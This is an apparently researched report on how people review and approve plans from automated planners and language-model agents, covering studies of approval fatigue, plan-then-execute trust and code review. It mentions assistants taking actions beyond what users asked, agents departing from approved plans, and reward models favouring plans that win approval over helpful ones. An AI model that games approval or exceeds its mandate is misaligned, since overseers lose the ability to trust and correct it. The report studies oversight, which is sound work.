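The basic display gave the recommended airport and runway. A second version added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, such as 55%. A third added the reasons for that estimate. With every version, pilots could check the airport's weather report and approach chart that the planner had used, or ask the planner about other airports.

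With the basic display, pilots checked the weather report or chart for 62% to 65% of recommendations. When the display showed a chance of success, with or without reasons, they did so for only 28% to 44%. How often they looked into other airports depended on the figure itself:

| Chance of success at the recommended airport | Figure hidden | Figure shown | Figure and reasons shown |
|---|---|---|---|
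| 80% to 100% | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| 40% to 65% | 73% | 76% | 78% |

A high figure seems to have reassured pilots enough that they stopped looking for alternatives, while a low one did not. The written reasons made no significant difference to either kind of checking, so the pilots did not give up because they had too much to read. One extra number was enough to reduce their checking, much as a single red bar dominated nurses' judgements in Ohio State University's experiment.

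Sadler and colleagues also conclude that transparency increased agreement with the planner, but they found no statistically significant effect. Agreement ranged from 73% to 95% across conditions, which left little room for an increase. The pilots did report trusting the planner more with the fuller displays.

The researchers set up every case so that no airport rated better than the recommended one in the planner's own risk calculation. The experiment therefore could not measure wrong approvals, and by the planner's standard, pilots who skipped the checks saved time without approving a worse airport.

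But that standard may not match a pilot's. In interviews, pilots said that a diversion airport's services for their own airline were among the most important factors, but they were not main factors in the planner's calculation. Some of the rejected recommendations may have been poor choices from the pilot's point of view. Because the experiment scored only whether a pilot agreed with the planner, it could not show which of them was right.

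It makes sense for operators to check less when the chance of success is high, if the figure is accurate. But a planner that overlooks a problem will probably also leave it out of its estimate. If the drone's planner assumes that a tailwind will arrive, it might show a 95% chance of completing the trip. The high figure would then discourage the operator from checking the wind, the check most likely to reveal the flaw.

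NASA later let users see and change how much weight the planner gave to factors such as travel time and medical facilities. In one example, the planner recommended Cheyenne for a medical emergency although Denver was closer, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, tested this display and an electronic checklist with four dispatchers and two pilots. With the new features, participants' average confidence in the airports they chose rose from 6.3 to 7.8 out of 9. The paper doesn't report whether their choices improved, so it is unclear whether the extra confidence was justified.

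In slides about the same project, Brandt, Russell and colleagues say that pilots also found the planner's numeric output misleading, so the team replaced it with descriptions in words. This changed how the display expressed its information rather than how much it contained.

### When people can see how a model works

Stronger evidence that clear information can also do harm comes from a different task. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw how much each feature, such as an extra bathroom, added to the price.

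People who saw how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only its prediction. The researchers had expected the clear model to help people notice such mistakes. They tested this with unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model predicted much too high a price.

The value that the model gave to a bathroom had a definite meaning, unlike the age of a report, and it even explained why the price was too high. The researchers suggest that people missed how odd the apartment was because they had too much information to take in. In a later experiment, the researchers drew participants' attention to the unusual features, and the clear model no longer put people at a disadvantage. Apparently, people could recognise the problem once they noticed those features.

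The amount of information may therefore matter even when every item is clear, particularly if the extra detail distracts the operator from the one fact that looks wrong. An operator reading exactly how the drone's planner weighs distance, wind and battery use might overlook that today's parcel is three times as heavy as usual. However, participants in the apartment experiments adjusted a price instead of approving or rejecting a plan, so the results don't show how often operators would approve a bad one.

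### Explanations that change when the plan is wrong

Experiments from 2026 with language models show that extra information can affect discrimination and willingness to approve separately. Based on the acceptance rates in Palod and colleagues' experiment, discrimination (d′) was about 0.2 for people who saw only a model's answer and 0.6 for those who also saw its reasoning. Willingness to approve (c) also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4, which slightly outweighed the better discrimination, so wrong approvals did not fall. An explanation can therefore help people tell good answers from bad ones without making them approve fewer bad ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that detailed traces made language-model reviewers less willing to approve, the opposite of what happened when RoboLeader's messages gave the age of its information.

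Like an overview, an explanation that reads the same for flawed and sound plans can't help an operator tell them apart, but it can make the operator more willing to approve either. For example, the explanation "One trip is quicker than two" may be true whether or not the drone has enough battery, so an operator who finds it persuasive will approve more flawed plans as well as more sound ones.

Designers can look for this problem before recruiting operators. They can generate plans with several kinds of known flaws and count how often the new information differs from what the display would show for a sound plan. They still have to test with people whether operators notice the difference and know what it means.

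## Why do people read details without checking them?

Suppose the delivery drone's 60-line log shows how much battery each leg uses. The figures add up to 110 units and the battery holds only 100, so the log contains everything the operator needs to spot the problem. The operator scrolls to the end and approves the flight anyway. They may have skipped the lines that mattered, or decided that checking wasn't worth the time. They may have taken the log's length as a sign of careful planning, or believed they understood the plan when they didn't. They may have clicked out of habit, or tried to check the plan and made a mistake. A shorter log would fix only some of these problems.

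### Limited attention

An operator who reads only part of a log can miss a flaw by chance. As an illustration, suppose they read 20 of the 60 lines, picked at random. If one line reveals the flaw, such as a parcel release at 20 metres, they will see it a third of the time. The battery flaw takes three lines, one for each leg, and the chance of reading all three is

(20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.033

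or about 3%. If the operator reads 40 lines instead of 20, the chance rises to 29%. If the designer removes 30 irrelevant lines and the operator still reads 20, it rises to 28%. Even then, the operator has to add up the figures.

People tend to read selectively, which can help or hurt them. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes programmers who handle many code suggestions by looking for certain keywords or structures. A drone operator who knows what usually goes wrong could similarly go straight to the battery figures, but one who starts at the top and stops after 20 lines may never reach the part about the flight home. The paper also describes stock traders whose job changed from making trades to monitoring automated ones. They couldn't keep up in real time, so they watched at a higher level of abstraction and missed more of the trades.

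If limited attention is the cause, people should skip less when there is less to read. In a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw a claim, an AI's verdict on it and two passages of evidence that they could open. Most participants (64%) opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. The study doesn't show how much more they would read before they began to skip.

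### The cost of checking

Operators may also skip lines on purpose. Checking a plan is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the plan has a flaw, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose 1% of drone plans have the battery flaw, a crash costs $1,000, and reading all 60 lines always reveals the flaw. A full check is worth 0.01 × $1,000 = $10, or 20 minutes of an operator's time at $30 an hour. Reading 20 lines at random finds the flaw only about 3% of the time, so it is worth about 33 cents, or 40 seconds. Per line, the partial check is worth a tenth as much as the full one. An operator who doesn't have time to read everything therefore has little reason to read anything, at least when the likely flaws involve several lines.

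The operator may also have less to lose than the company. If a crash costs the operator only the equivalent of $20 in trouble at work, a full check is worth 20 cents to them, or 24 seconds of their time. The company would want them to read the log, but they would be better off approving the plan unread.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the effort and benefits of checking affect how often people accept an AI's wrong suggestions. In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was usually wrong one time in five. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

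| Change to the task | Participants compared | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added to the suggestion | 340 | No clear change in small and medium mazes, fewer in large ones |
| Path written in words instead of highlighted | 340 | More in medium and large mazes |
| Highlighting turned blue after the path crossed a wall | 15 saw this version | None |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct answer instead of 1 cent | 114 | Fewer |

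In the fifth experiment, 76 people could give up part of their reward to see the path. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

The written and highlighted paths contained the same information, so the difference between them probably comes from the effort of tracing a list of moves through a maze. The effect of the bonus is even stronger evidence that people choose how much to check, because money doesn't make a maze easier to solve. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe a similar choice, saying that how closely they oversee an AI assistant depends on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the assistant and the time they have.

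Mazes suit this kind of explanation unusually well, though. Users can see at a glance that a suggestion is wrong if its path crosses a wall, but no single line of the drone's log shows a problem with the battery. The maze AI also made mistakes often enough to be worth checking. When a planner is nearly always right, p is small, and users may think, in the words of *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), "It usually gets things right, so why bother?"

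### Detail taken as proof

An operator might treat a detailed log as evidence that someone or something has already checked the plan. The details would then make them more willing to approve the plan, whether or not it was sound.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in two of three tasks. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, about as often as people working alone. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a short written argument for the logic questions and a highlighting of the words that supported the answer for the reviews.

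When people saw explanations for the AI's chosen answer, they did better if the AI was right. If it was wrong, they did worse on the beer reviews and logic questions, but about 5% better on the book reviews. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less.

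Only about 5% of the people who saw explanations said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% said they used them to read faster. The question was open-ended, so more people may have done either without mentioning it. But the second answer suggests another reason for the mistakes on the beer reviews. Someone who reads only the highlighted praise can miss the complaint at the end, and that mistake comes from inattention rather than too much trust in detail. The logic questions are better evidence that explanations persuade people, because their explanations didn't highlight anything. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every wrong answer, with the same tone and about the same conciseness as the arguments for the right ones.

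*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people take length itself as proof by varying the length of language models' explanations for their answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, and they were more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Most had no expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, so a drone operator who could check the battery figures might rely less on the length of the log.

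People also seem to judge answers less accurately when an explanation satisfies them. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with science and mathematics problems, half of the AI's answers were wrong. When people said the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They may have called the reasoning helpful because they already agreed with the answer. Park and colleagues found that agreement with a model's answer was the strongest influence on trust in it, even when the reasoning was flawed.

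Other results count against this cause. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, people who saw a written path accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who saw no path, so the extra text did not reassure them. In the fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations didn't increase overreliance either, and participants often used the evidence to identify misleading explanations. In both tasks, people could check the explanation against something, either the maze walls or a passage of evidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's similar argument that explanations rarely improve joint performance because they don't help people verify the answer.

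Findings on confidence are also mixed. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), raters' average confidence in their wrong answers rose from 3.46 with no explanation to 3.90 with the fullest explanation. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

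### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises their work, people feel they know how a bicycle or a zip works until they have to explain it in detail, and then their confidence falls sharply.

A detailed log could produce the same illusion. An operator reads "climb to 60 metres, turn to heading 140, descend", follows each step easily, and concludes that they understand the flight, but they may have no idea how much battery is left at B. Unlike someone who takes detail as proof, this operator is overestimating their own grasp of the plan rather than the planner, so they might make the same mistake with a planner they distrusted.

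*Irresponsible Counselors* describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of an AI system. They felt they understood the system but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) concludes that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance.

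Prediction tests like this one can reveal the illusion, but they don't show whether it causes wrong approvals. An experimenter could find out by asking half of the operators to explain how the drone gets home before they decide. If the illusion is the cause, those operators should become less confident and catch more flaws. The other half should spend the same time rereading the log, because rereading alone could account for some of the improvement.

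### Habit

People may learn to approve requests without reading them when nearly every request is harmless. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that they approve out of habit, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if that many were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

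Anthropic also tested people with dangerous commands, which gives better evidence. According to the developer blog Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands (14%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Habit would produce a decline like this, but so could a reviewer who weighs the effort of checking against its benefit. Suppose a reviewer starts by treating every possible rate of dangerous requests as equally likely. After n harmless requests in a row, they should put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1 ÷ (n + 2). This chance starts at 50% and falls to about 2% after 50 requests, so checking becomes less worthwhile. Reviewers can also underestimate the rate, because they will count a dangerous command as harmless if they approve it and nothing visibly goes wrong.

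An experimenter could test whether reviewers stop reading out of habit or because they decide it isn't worth the effort. After the fiftieth request, the experimenter would announce a large bonus for catching flaws. Reviewers who had decided that reading wasn't worth the effort should start again, while those acting from habit should keep approving requests without reading them, at least for a while. Tired reviewers might do either.

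Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but this rate doesn't show how many flawed plans they approve. Hyrax infers from it that users read plans carefully but click through individual requests by reflex. Plans may also need changes more often than commands do, and users may reject a plan just to ask for a revision.

An experiment suggests that reducing the number of requests is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask"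 or "never" for each of four types of action.

| Who decided when to ask | Requests per person | Average time per request | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (it asked every time) | 18.0 | 8 seconds | 40% |
| A model | 10.0 | 12 seconds | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 9 seconds | 67% |

The first group received the most requests but approved the fewest unrequested actions, which suggests that more requests do not always make decisions less careful. It also spent the least time on each request. However, 18 requests in a few minutes are probably too few to form a habit. The comparison with the third group is also uneven, because its members were asked only about the types of action for which they had chosen "ask", and Yan recruited some of them later to enlarge the group.

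Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. At least 84% of each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the help. But people in the third group also approved 24 of 56 actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Yan's data can't show why they changed their minds.

### When the check itself is hard

An operator can also read everything, try to check it and still reach the wrong answer. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave people exact and complete rules for a team of simulated robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The robots had to take a flag back to their home area without meeting an opponent. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a mathematical notation for what must happen and when.

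The 62 participants each judged 30 sets of rules. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win the game, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could follow the rules. Each set was shown as the original formula, an indented English version or a decision tree. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorer won another $25.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. Neither the format nor the complexity of the rules significantly affected their accuracy, though they preferred the English version. The rules were only 17 to 49 symbols long, so length alone is unlikely to explain the errors.

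Participants approved the rules more often than they rejected them, even when the rules allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. But a single losing plan made the rules invalid, so participants had to rule out every losing plan to approve the rules correctly.

A drone operator could make the same mistake with the rule "deliver to A, deliver to B and return." The operator might approve it while thinking only of the slower flight, which needs 95 units, but the rule also permits the flight that needs 110.

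People who knew more about formal methods, the field that uses such notation, tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28). The 13 people most familiar with the field were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other participants' confidence was only a slightly better guide to whether their answers were right.

Approving one plan should be easier than approving rules that cover many plans. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Greenman and colleagues in which people checked whether one sequence of events obeyed a logical rule. Those people did better, although they also had some training in logic and only two answers to choose from. They still found it harder to recognise sequences that broke the rule than sequences that obeyed it.

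Format mattered in the mazes but not here, perhaps because highlighting a path saves people more work than translating a formula into English. People with a highlighted path don't have to trace it themselves and only have to look for a wall, while people reading a translated formula don't have to decode the symbols but still have to work out what the rules allow. A running battery total would probably improve the drone's log more than clearer wording would, because it does the addition for the operator.

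### What each cause predicts about a shorter display

An experimenter can separate difficulty from the other causes by telling operators that the plan has a flaw, giving them plenty of time and paying them to find it. If they still can't find it, the check is too hard for them. Otherwise, they probably had the ability but didn't use it in ordinary review.

We would also expect different results depending on the cause if a designer cut the drone's log from 60 lines to 30 but kept every line relevant to the battery.

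| Main cause | Predicted effect of the shorter log | Change that should help more |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Fewer wrong approvals, because operators read more of the relevant lines | Put the three battery figures together |
| Cost of checking | Fewer, if the check becomes quick enough to be worthwhile | Show the running total, or give operators a larger stake in the result |
| Detail taken as proof | Fewer, even among operators who would have read all 60 lines | Show evidence that operators can check |
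| Illusion of explanatory depth | Little change, or more if the plan now seems simpler | Ask operators to predict the battery level at B |
| Habit | Little change, because operators approve just as many plans | Ask for approval less often, and only when it matters |
| Difficulty of the check | Little change, because operators still have to do the same reasoning | Have software do part of the reasoning |

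These predictions depend on the designer knowing which lines matter. A shorter log that leaves out the battery use for the flight home would hide the flaw, just as the overview does.

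## What happens when people approve plans written by language-model agents?

Language models write fluent, well-organised plans even when the plans are wrong. In one experiment, people trusted flawed plans from a language-model assistant as often as sound ones. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out.

### How plan approval works

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work in a loop. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), they read and edit files and run commands and tests until they reach their goal or a stopping condition. If an agent chooses each action only after seeing the result of the last one, nobody has a complete plan to review.

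Coding tools often include a plan mode, in which the agent investigates the code, writes a plan and changes the code only after the developer approves. Researchers call this arrangement "plan-then-execute". The plan is usually an overview, such as a list of files with a sentence on what to change in each. *Waypoint* (2026) describes such plans as a way to authorise work, because developers can object before the agent starts and compare the finished code with the plan afterwards. This works only if developers can recognise a bad plan and the agent follows the plan they approve.

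### Trust in six everyday plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people recognise bad plans. They gave 248 online participants an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and six simulated errands. Each plan had numbered steps with sub-steps, and the assistant turned each numbered step into a single action, such as a payment. Three of the plans were sound: setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The other three had flaws:

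- For a currency exchange, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, so the assistant would carry out only the first.
- For a credit card payment, the user gave the last five digits of the card. The plan had no step for looking up the full number.
- For a television repair, the plan ended with a step for notifying the user, which matched none of the assistant's available actions.

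About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the rest could not. Within each half, some supervised the assistant as it worked, approving or correcting each action, while others let it run alone. For each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan that the researchers rated 5 out of 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating.

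Across the four groups, the share of participants with calibrated trust ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 on the flawed plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 on the sound ones. The overall average was 0.50, the same score a person would get by trusting every plan when half are sound.

The clearest evidence comes from the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, because they all judged the same ones. Based on the published averages, they trusted 87% of both the flawed and the sound plans. Their d′ was therefore about zero, and their c was about 1.1, a strong leaning towards trust.

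In the study, trust was also better calibrated for better plans, with a correlation of 0.72. This mostly follows from how the score works, because people who trust nearly everything will be right whenever the plan is sound. The correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.06.

Participants in this experiment who couldn't edit a plan couldn't reject it either, and the assistant carried it out whatever they answered when asked whether they trusted it. Trusting a plan was therefore not quite the same as approving it, and participants might have read more carefully if their answer had authorised a real payment.

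### How bad were the flawed plans?

The ratings were also a poor guide to which plans worked. The table shows how often people who couldn't edit the plans trusted each one, and how often the assistant got the right result when it ran alone.

| Errand | Researchers' rating (of 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct result, original plan | Correct result, plan open to editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 84% | 0% | 10% |
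| Credit card payment | 3 | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Television repair | 3 | 94% | 44% | 36% |
| Alarms | 5 | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| Flights | 5 | 86% | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 3% |

The exchange plan always failed, but only because of its format. It put both transactions in one step, and the assistant could take only one action per step. The amounts were right, and an assistant without that limit might have completed the plan. Participants had learned about the limit in a tutorial, but anyone who checked only the plan's content would have found nothing wrong.

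According to the paper's appendix, the assistant cannot complete the errand in the credit card plan without the full card number, yet it got the right result 78% of the time with no user involved. Participants who trusted this plan were usually right about the outcome, but the scoring counted them as wrong.

The plan for the trip, by contrast, was sound, but the assistant then tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the instructions, which nobody could have learned from reading the plan.

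Regrouping the plans by outcome doesn't make the participants look more discerning. Their rate of trust was 88% for the three plans that usually worked and 86% for the three that usually failed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people trust a neatly written plan by default. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would notice a serious mistake in a plan's content, such as a wrong amount of money, because none of the flawed plans contained one.

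GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. Current agents can usually take several actions to complete one step, so the flaw in the exchange plan would probably do no harm today. Better planners should produce fewer flawed plans, but the flaws that remain may be harder to notice.

### What editing and supervision changed

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their trust was no better calibrated. Editing raised the average rating of the exchange plan from 2.0 to about 2.4, but lowered the ratings of all three sound plans by 0.3 to 0.5 points. He and colleagues excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans, so editing probably did slightly more harm across all participants.

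When the assistant ran alone, editing raised the success rate for the exchange by 10 percentage points and lowered it for the alarms by 20. These were the only two errands on which editing made a statistically significant difference. If flawed plans always gained 10 points and sound plans always lost 20, editing would pay off only when

0.10e > 0.20(1 − e)

where e is the share of plans with a flaw. That means more than two thirds of the plans would have to be flawed. The exact threshold depends heavily on which errands one chooses, but the reason for it is general. People who can't tell which plans are flawed will also change sound ones, and the better the planner, the more sound plans there are to damage.

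Supervising the assistant helped most with the trip, where people could reject a bad itinerary when they saw it. The success rate rose from 6% to 23% with the original plan. Averaged over all six errands, however, neither editing nor supervision made a reliable difference:

| | Assistant ran alone | User supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 54% | 53% |
| Plan open to editing | 47% | 56% |

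Both kinds of involvement increased people's mental workload and lowered their confidence. One participant found the planning stage "really challenging" and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Another called the plans "far, far too detailed" and doubted that people need to see everything the AI will do.

Shortening the plans to their main steps would not by itself have exposed the flaws. The exchange plan's main steps, "log in to user account" and "conduct foreign exchange transactions", give little sign that the second transaction won't happen.

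### What approval means at work

Atlassian, a software company, has measured plan approval in everyday use. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's coding agent, HULA, which was built on GPT-4. An engineer selects a task in Jira, the company's task-tracking software. HULA lists files likely to be relevant and writes a plan for changing each one. The engineer can edit the plan or ask for a new one. Once the engineer approves the plan, HULA writes the code. If the engineer is satisfied with the code, they submit it as a pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review.

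The table follows the tasks on which engineers used HULA during two months in 2024.

| Stage | Tasks | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer submitted a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Colleagues accepted the change | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82% of HULA's plans but submitted only 25% of the resulting code. The researchers treat the approval rate as a sign that HULA plans well, but other results make this doubtful. In a survey of 109 people who had used HULA to generate code for at least one task, only 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task description. In a separate test, HULA worked without human help on 369 tasks that engineers had already completed, and its list of files to change exactly matched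 theirs for only 15% of the tasks. Its plans in live use may have been better, because engineers could correct the list of files and add to the task description.

A more likely explanation for the high approval rate is that approving a plan carried almost no risk for the engineers. They could look at the code and throw it away if it was bad, so approval may often have meant "let's see what it does". A delivery drone's operator can't start over once the battery runs out. An approval rate from a reversible task is therefore weak evidence of how carefully people would review an irreversible one.

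The figures can't give a wrong-approval rate either, because nobody recorded which plans were flawed. Some of the 94 unapproved plans may have belonged to engineers who stopped using the tool. Other engineers may have developed HULA's code by hand on a separate copy of the project, so the count of pull requests could miss their work. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later reported about 900 accepted pull requests.

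HULA's users also wanted to move more freely between planning and coding. Fourteen survey respondents reported difficulty returning to an earlier stage to change something. A developer may discover what is wrong with a plan only after approving it and seeing the code.

### How developers oversee agents

Developers also limit the mistakes an agent can make by giving it smaller tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents. The developers mostly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. On production software, they usually delegated only small, well-defined tasks that the agent could finish in a "few dozen seconds to a minute". A small task is easier to check and usually does less damage if it goes wrong, but developers lose this safeguard when they hand over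 long projects.

Repeated success seems to make people check less. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they examined an AI system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were short of time or little was at stake. These interviews are consistent with the falling detection rate in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, but they don't make its cause any clearer.

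### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested how well 36 people who could program in Python reviewed an agent's finished code. This review happens later than plan approval but depends on similar judgements. Each participant used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

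They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was about 4.0 when they missed a defect and about 4.2 when they fixed one.

Few of these failures came from not checking at all. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

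| What participants did | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the automatic one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed another two defects in other ways. The biggest drop came between the first two rows, where participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them, and running the supplied example did not reveal this. A participant could have exposed the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

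If defective code passes a check, the check can't reveal the defect, just as an overview that fits both sound and flawed plans can't reveal the flaw. The check may even do harm by making the reviewer more confident. One participant ran the test cases and the automatic check, saw that both passed, and "assumed the solution was correct".

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator of whether they had fixed a silent defect than their confidence was. They rated their thoroughness at 4.1 out of 5 on average when they fixed one and 3.5 when they missed one. Success also rose with programming skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people apparently didn't learn to review work by delegating it.

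Seeing their own failures may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, they learned which of their solutions were wrong, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks no more often, but aimed them better. They may also have realized that the experiment contained traps, as one of them said. In ordinary work, a developer may never find out about a missed defect.

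An obvious failure made people more alert only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects after an obvious failure (40%) as before one (39%).

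Success rates also depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the 39% average can't be used to estimate how many defects developers miss at work. Several participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### The plans people prefer

A developer who compares two plans may do little better than one who judges a single plan. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked 126 people to answer mathematics and trivia questions with the help of plans written by language models. For each question, participants picked which of two plans they thought would help them more, then followed one chosen at random, using a calculator or web search. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

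The researchers measured a plan's helpfulness by how accurately and quickly people answered questions using it, after adjusting for differences in skill. The plan people preferred was the more helpful one less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People did about as well with plans they had disliked as with those they had preferred, so individual taste doesn't explain the mismatch.

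Balepur and colleagues found that people tended to prefer shorter plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted which plan helped. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answer. Balepur's participants expected to do the work themselves, which may have made short plans more appealing. When the team examined 129 cases in which people had preferred the less helpful plan, it found that they had missed unexpected flaws, been swayed by steps that sounded good, or avoided unfamiliar methods.

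These plans were instructions for people, whereas an operator approves a plan for an agent to carry out. The researchers had also checked the plans' quality, so participants were often choosing between two workable plans, which is harder than telling a good plan from a disastrous one. The result still matters for how planners learn, because developers often use people's choices between two responses to build a reward model, a program that scores a language model's new responses during training. The reward models in this study gave higher scores to the plans people preferred than to the plans that helped them. Training on such scores could make planners better at winning approval without making them better at planning.

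### Does the agent carry out the approved plan?

The drone's operator can correctly approve two trips with a battery swap between them, but the drone will still run out of power if the agent skips the swap. Similarly, in He and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the runs with a top-rated plan gave the wrong result. Nearly half of those failures involved a wrong detail in an action, such as the date or amount.

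In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how closely agents follow their own plans. Three language models each wrote a plan, then received it as guidance while choosing one action at a time. A program checked whether the agent carried out every checkable step in the planned order, ignoring extra actions. The table gives the range of results across the three models on four standard tests of agents.

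| Test | Runs that kept to the plan | Shortest plans | Plans of more than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 22–27% | 53–92% | 0% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 28–45% | 62–73% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 12–25% | 33–48% | 0–4% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 42–68% | 66–85% | 5–33% |

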